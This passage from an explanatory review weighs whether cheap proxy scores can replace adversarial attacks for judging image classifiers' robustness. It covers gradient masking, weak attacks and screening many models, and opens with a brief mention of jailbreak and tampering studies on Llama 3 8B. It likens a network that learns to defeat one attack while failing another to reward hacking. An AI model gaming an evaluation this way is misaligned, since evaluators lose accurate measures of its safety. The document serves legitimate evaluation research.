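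There is much less evidence for jailbreaks. Che and colleagues repeated the experiment on nine versions of Llama 3 8B, eight of them trained to refuse harmful requests. Retraining again tended to succeed more often than prompt attacks, but with only nine models they found no clear correlation between the two kinds of attack. Tampering did correlate well with a separate commercial attack that uses several turns of conversation. Since every model in both experiments came from Llama 3 8B, neither shows whether tampering can rank models from different developers.

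## Why do many researchers hold that proxies cannot replace attacks?

Many researchers who specialise in breaking defences would not accept a proxy as a replacement for attacks, even if it ranked every known model correctly. They developed most of their arguments while criticising weak attacks and averaged scores. Only a few of the arguments, such as Goodfellow's critique of CLEVER, address attack-free proxies directly. Some also count against attack suites.

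### Evidence that anyone can check

A successful attack produces an altered input that anyone with the model can run to confirm the failure. Zimmermann and colleagues compare a claim of robustness to a theorem, and the evaluation to its proof. The claim covers every possible attacker, so a single counterexample refutes it. A proxy score, whether good or bad, provides neither a counterexample to the claim nor a proof of it.

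This argument applies only to the images that a suite breaks, which prove an upper bound on robust accuracy. There is no comparable proof that the other images are safe. Zimmermann and colleagues think the field puts the burden of proof in the wrong place, because critics currently have to break a defence to discredit it, when finding a flaw in its evaluation should be enough. They assume that a defence is not robust until its designers show otherwise. By that standard, neither a failed attack nor a high proxy score is sufficient evidence of robustness.

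### Typical inputs and the worst input

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) describes a system that fails once in a billion random trials. An evaluator who runs a million trials has a chance of just under 0.1 percent of seeing a failure, so the system will almost certainly look the same as one that never fails. An attacker who searches for the failure, however, may find it quickly. Many proxies can miss rare failures in the same way because they average a margin, a slope or a distance between features over ordinary inputs.

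Two functions of a single number x show how little such samples can reveal. Suppose a model answers A while its score is positive, and consider the scores

f(x) = 1 − x

g(x) = 1 − x − 2 · max( 0, 1 − |x − 0.005| / 0.001 ).

The extra term in g creates a narrow dip between 0.004 and 0.006. Both functions have the same score and the same slope at 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on, so any proxy computed from samples at these points gives the same robustness estimate for both models. But at x = 0, the minimal perturbation is 1 for f and about 0.0045 for g.

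Random sampling would soon find this dip, which covers 0.2 percent of the range from 0 to 1. Random sampling stops working when the function has more inputs, because a dip that covers a tenth of the range in each of 20 inputs fills only 10⁻²⁰ of the volume.

An attack could miss the dip too, because the slope at x = 0 doesn't reveal it and a step of 0.01 passes over it. The example therefore proves, as Goodfellow's staircase does, that samples cannot guarantee robustness, but it doesn't prove that attacks are better. Attacks have an advantage when the slope leads towards the failures.

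In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) compared PGD with SPSA, an attack that uses no gradients, on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. SPSA picks a random direction, compares the model's scores a short distance away on either side of the image, and averages many such comparisons to decide where to move. These comparisons can reveal failures that the slope at a single point doesn't. Only 0.2 percent of images withstood PGD but not SPSA, so failures that PGD misses and SPSA finds seem to be rare in adversarially trained networks.

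Averaging results across attacks can also mislead an evaluator who does run them. In *A critique of the DeepSec Platform for Security Analysis*, Carlini (2019) objects that DeepSec rated defences by their average accuracy across many attacks. If a defence keeps 90 percent accuracy against nine attacks and 0 percent against a tenth, its average is 81 percent, but a real attacker would use the tenth. DeepSec gave its highest average on CIFAR-10 to a defence that earlier attacks had shown to be less robust than Mądry's adversarial training.

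### Correlations and new defences

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues warn that existing attacks may fail on a new defence because researchers have tuned them on earlier defences. A proxy may also fail on a new defence, because its correlation with robustness describes only the models in the sample. Even within that sample, a correlation across all the models can disappear or reverse within groups of them (Simpson's paradox).

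Dong, Fu and colleagues give an example in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification* where the score comes from an attack that takes little compute. They tested CIFAR-10 networks at a budget of 8/255 with FGSM, a single-step attack, and BIM, which is PGD without a random start. The figures are percentages of images classified correctly.

| Defence | FGSM | BIM | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
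| Mądry's adversarial training | 56.0 | 48.3 | 7.7 |
| TRADES | 60.9 | 56.8 | 4.1 |
| Certified training | 36.6 | 34.3 | 2.3 |
| Networks trained to disagree | 56.0 | 12.2 | 43.8 |

A researcher who had seen only the first three defences would have concluded that FGSM overstates accuracy by a few points and predicted about 50 percent for the fourth.

An evaluator can adapt an attack to a new defence. They could also adapt a proxy, as CLEVER's designers did, but that requires studying the defence in the same way.

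### What happens when developers optimise the score

Uesato and colleagues treat accuracy under a particular attack as a proxy for true robust accuracy, and call the gap between the two the model's obscurity to that attack. Developers can raise accuracy under the attack by making the model either more robust or more obscure. In 2017, a defence that cleans images with a neural network won a competition against more than 100 attacks that had no access to it. On ImageNet, it kept 75 percent accuracy against images made to fool the undefended classifier, but accuracy fell to zero when Uesato and colleagues ran PGD on the whole system.

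These results concern weak attacks. Carlos Gomes's figures in *Measuring the False Sense of Security* allow a similar check of an attack-free score, the size of the loss gradient, where smaller gradients should mean a more robust network. Three of Gomes's CIFAR-10 networks were trained with a penalty on the gradients of their outputs, which comes close to optimising this score. The adversarially trained networks in the table were trained with perturbations of up to 8/255.

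| Training | Average gradient size | Accuracy under AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.068 | 0.0 |
| Weak gradient penalty | 0.044 | 4.0 |
| Medium gradient penalty | 0.032 | 6.0 |
| Strong gradient penalty | 0.025 | 10.0 |
| Single-step adversarial training | 0.052 | 21.0 |
| PGD adversarial training | 0.020 | 27.5 |

The penalty improved robustness, but much less than one would expect from the score. The network trained with the strong penalty has gradients half as large as those of the network given single-step adversarial training, but is only half as robust. Alqithami's networks, which were trained for better class separation, had the same problem more severely.

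A network can also learn to defeat a measure without the developer intending it. Gomes trained a network on FGSM perturbations of up to 16/255. It correctly classified 71 percent of unaltered images, 77 percent of images attacked with FGSM at 8/255, and none of those attacked with PGD. Gomes notes that other researchers have likened this to reward hacking, in which a system learns to earn a reward without doing the intended task.

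### Attack results are also estimates

The main reply is that attack suites share many of the proxies' weaknesses. Goodfellow accepted this in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, writing that CLEVER "suffers from the same flaw as the attack-based methodology".

Pintor and colleagues measured how large the errors can be by comparing the two APGD attacks from AutoAttack with attacks corrected using their indicators. Against one defence that rejects suspicious images, APGD with the DLR loss left 68 percent accuracy and the corrected attack left 1 percent. Against k-winners-take-all, the figures were 28 and 9 percent. On each of six more recent defences, APGD failed on at least two of ten images even with no limit on the size of the change. An attacker with no limit can always succeed, so Pintor and colleagues consider these evaluations unreliable.

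Breaking a defence doesn't prove that the attack was strong. Zimmermann and colleagues used planted adversarial inputs to test the improved attacks that had broken thirteen defences, and four of those attacks failed the test. Software errors can also weaken an attack. Carlini's own version of FGSM succeeded on 66 percent of images against a network for which the platform he was criticising had reported a 30.4 percent success rate. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) notes that researchers often compare attacks using different models, implementations and amounts of computation, which makes it hard to know which attack is strongest.

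Attacks and proxies both only estimate robustness. But a correctly run attack can only overestimate it, so when several attacks on a non-random model disagree, the lowest accuracy is the best estimate. Evaluators have no such rule for choosing between proxies that disagree.

Another reply is that robust accuracy is itself a proxy for security. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) points out that researchers use norms to represent what people can distinguish, although the norms have no basis in human perception. It calls for a broader set of proxy metrics based on realistic attackers. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues agree that norm-based threat models are highly limited, but defend them because a model that fails against small changes will almost certainly also fail against a more realistic attacker.

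Guo, Bao and colleagues (2021), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework for Deep Model Robustness*, argue that designers who rely only on accuracy and attack success rates miss weaknesses in their defences. They propose 23 metrics, including how much of the network the test images activate and how confident the model is in its wrong answers. Many of these metrics require attacked images, so their argument supports using more metrics alongside attacks rather than replacing attacks.

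### Cost and ranking

Developers also argue that full attack runs take too much computation while a model is still changing. Scionis and colleagues criticise AutoAttack because its computation and quality are fixed together, so users can't choose a version that needs less computation. In practice, researchers cut it down themselves. For lack of computing power, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) used a quarter of the test images and 40 steps instead of 100. It also left out FAB, because that attack was much less effective and posed no threat to the models tested. These changes cut gradient steps by at least 90 percent, and the paper's accuracies were only about half a percentage point higher than those on RobustBench.

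*Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (2022) presents an attack that needs less computation than AutoAttack. The attack chooses starting points suited to each model and stops running steps on images that prove hard to attack. The amount of computation AutoAttack needs is therefore as much a reason to develop faster attacks as to use proxies.

Many decisions need only a ranking of models. For example, a developer choosing between two training methods may not need to know the exact robustness of either. But the ranking still depends on the threat model. Dong and colleagues found that TRADES was more robust than Mądry's adversarial training at a budget of 0.05 and less robust at 0.15. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026) studies how comparisons between models change as the budget grows. It considers both a model's initial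 margin and how far that margin drifts under attack. A score computed only from unaltered inputs doesn't measure the drift.

### Uses that both sides can accept

None of the objections rules out using a proxy to decide what to attack. A developer can use one to shortlist candidates or, as in the experiments by Beyer and colleagues, to choose which checkpoints from a training run to attack. If the proxy is wrong, the developer wastes some computation or loses a good candidate, but the final robustness figure still comes from an attack.

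An evaluator can also use a measure that needs little compute to detect that an attack may be failing. Carlini, one of the strongest critics of weak evaluations, helped develop the indicators that Pintor and colleagues use for this. Two of them check for zero or unstable gradients on only ten images before the main attack starts.

Gomes wanted a measure of how severely a network masks its gradients, so that an evaluator would not need to design a new attack for every suspicious model. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* tests five:

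- Gradient size is the average length of the loss gradient.
- Linearisation error is the difference between a logit's actual value at a nearby point and the value predicted from its slope, divided by the actual value.
- FGSM–PGD similarity compares the direction of a single gradient step with the direction that ten steps of PGD eventually find.
- PGD collinearity compares the perturbations after successive steps of PGD.
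- Robustness information compares the gradient at the image with the gradient at the nearest adversarial input that DeepFool finds.

The last three use cosine similarity, which for two directions u and v is u · v / (‖u‖₂‖v‖₂). It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. If the first step points along (3, 4) and PGD ends up along (4, 3), the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. If PGD ends up along (−4, 3), the similarity is 0, and the first step did not indicate which direction the attack should take.

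FGSM–PGD similarity and PGD collinearity worked best, and robustness information worked worst. The table shows the two best measures alongside percent accuracy at a budget of 8/255. Adversarial Interpolation and Feature Scatter are published defences that showed signs of masking.

| Network | FGSM | PGD | AutoAttack | FGSM–PGD similarity | PGD collinearity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 43.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
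| PGD adversarial training | 35.0 | 29.5 | 27.5 | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| FGSM training at 16/255 | 77.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Adversarial Interpolation | 76.0 | 73.5 | 39.0 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Feature Scatter | 71.5 | 67.5 | 39.0 | 0.48 | 0.31 |

The nine other published defences had similarities of 0.65 to 0.77, well above those of the two masked ones. Adversarial Interpolation looked like the most robust of the eleven when tested with PGD alone, so a warning would have been valuable. It would also have taken little compute, since FGSM and ten steps of PGD need 11 gradients per image, compared with 1,900 for the gradient attacks in AutoAttack.

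A low similarity doesn't prove masking, because the undefended network also has one, but it is suspicious when the model also has high accuracy under a gradient attack. Gomes notes that normal values differ between architectures, so the evaluator first needs a score from a robust network of the same design. The measures can also miss some kinds of masking. If a model's gradient consistently points in a useless direction, FGSM and PGD will give similar results and both fail, so a high similarity is not evidence of robustness.

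### Screening 100 models

Suppose a developer has 100 models but only enough compute to run AutoAttack on ten. The 100 models' robust accuracies follow a normal distribution with a mean of 50 percent and a standard deviation of 5 points. The developer also has a proxy with a Kendall's τ of 0.44, the same as the best attack-free measure in the study of 1,344 networks. If the proxy's scores are normally distributed too, that τ corresponds to a Pearson's r of about 0.64. For simplicity, assume that AutoAttack's results are exact.

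| Method | Models attacked | Expected robust accuracy of the chosen model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Attack every model and take the best | 100 | 62.5 |
| Attack ten random models and take the best | 10 | 57.7 |
| Take the model with the highest proxy score | 0 | 58.0 |
| Attack the ten models with the highest proxy scores and take the best | 10 | 61.8 |

The proxy is useful for choosing a shortlist of models to attack, but it is a poor way to choose a single model. Attacking only the shortlisted models achieves nearly the same result as attacking all 100, with a tenth of the attack runs.

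One of the models could instead be gradient-masked, like Adversarial Interpolation, with 73.5 percent accuracy under PGD and 39 percent under AutoAttack. If the proxy ranks it first, a developer who trusts the proxy alone gets 39 percent robust accuracy instead of an expected 58 percent. A developer who runs AutoAttack on the proxy's shortlist discovers the problem, and the wasted place on the shortlist lowers the expected result by only about 0.1 points. But a developer who saves time by running PGD instead chooses the masked model, because it appears to have the highest accuracy, at 73.5 percent.

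The entrant affects only 99 of the 4,950 pairs of models, so the correlation, τ, falls slightly, from 0.44 to about 0.41. A researcher who looked only at τ would hardly notice the entrant, even though it ruins the choice of a winner.

Screening is also less safe when developers know which proxy an evaluator uses. Ten models that use gradient masking could fill the shortlist, and the evaluator would then be using AutoAttack to select the best of ten weak models. The evaluator can reduce this risk by checking for masking before ranking the models and reserving a few shortlist places for randomly chosen models.

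### What a fair test of a proxy requires

The sample should include undefended and gradient-masked models, and the researcher should report results with and without them. The table uses Gomes's published figures to show how much including them matters. It gives the share of model pairs that each of two low-compute measures puts in the same order as AutoAttack, ignoring ties. The first is accuracy under FGSM, and the second is gradient size, with smaller gradients counted as more robust.

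| Networks | FGSM accuracy (%) | Gradient size (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nine published defences without signs of masking | 85 | 84 |
| The same nine and three undefended networks | 90 | 91 |
| The same nine and the two masked defences | 60 | 86 |

Adding undefended networks makes both measures look better, because most of the new pairs are easy. Adding two masked networks makes FGSM accuracy almost useless, but gradient size still works because these two networks have unusually large gradients. Gradient size would fail on a staircase function, whose gradient is zero almost everywhere. The sample therefore needs several kinds of masking, and it is too small to show that gradient size is a good proxy in general.

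The reference attack has to be strong enough for every model in the sample. Testing randomised defences and those without usable gradients therefore requires adaptive attacks and a check that those attacks work.

A researcher should fix the proxy's formula, settings and direction in advance, then test it on defences that were not used to choose them. If one network is held out for testing, all other networks trained with the same method should be held out too. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues recommend testing new attacks on defences already known to be broken and on models deliberately built to fail. Both would be good tests for proxies too. For example, a researcher could plant adversarial inputs in a network, as Zimmermann and colleagues do, and check whether the proxy's score falls.

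Finally, evaluators should compare the proxy with an attack that takes the same time. RDI is about 30 times faster than PGD, so it takes roughly as long as running PGD on 330 of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images. At 50 percent accuracy, the estimate from those 330 images has a margin of error of about 5 points, which is small enough to separate many models. RDI saves an evaluator time only if it ranks new defences better than PGD does on those 330 images.
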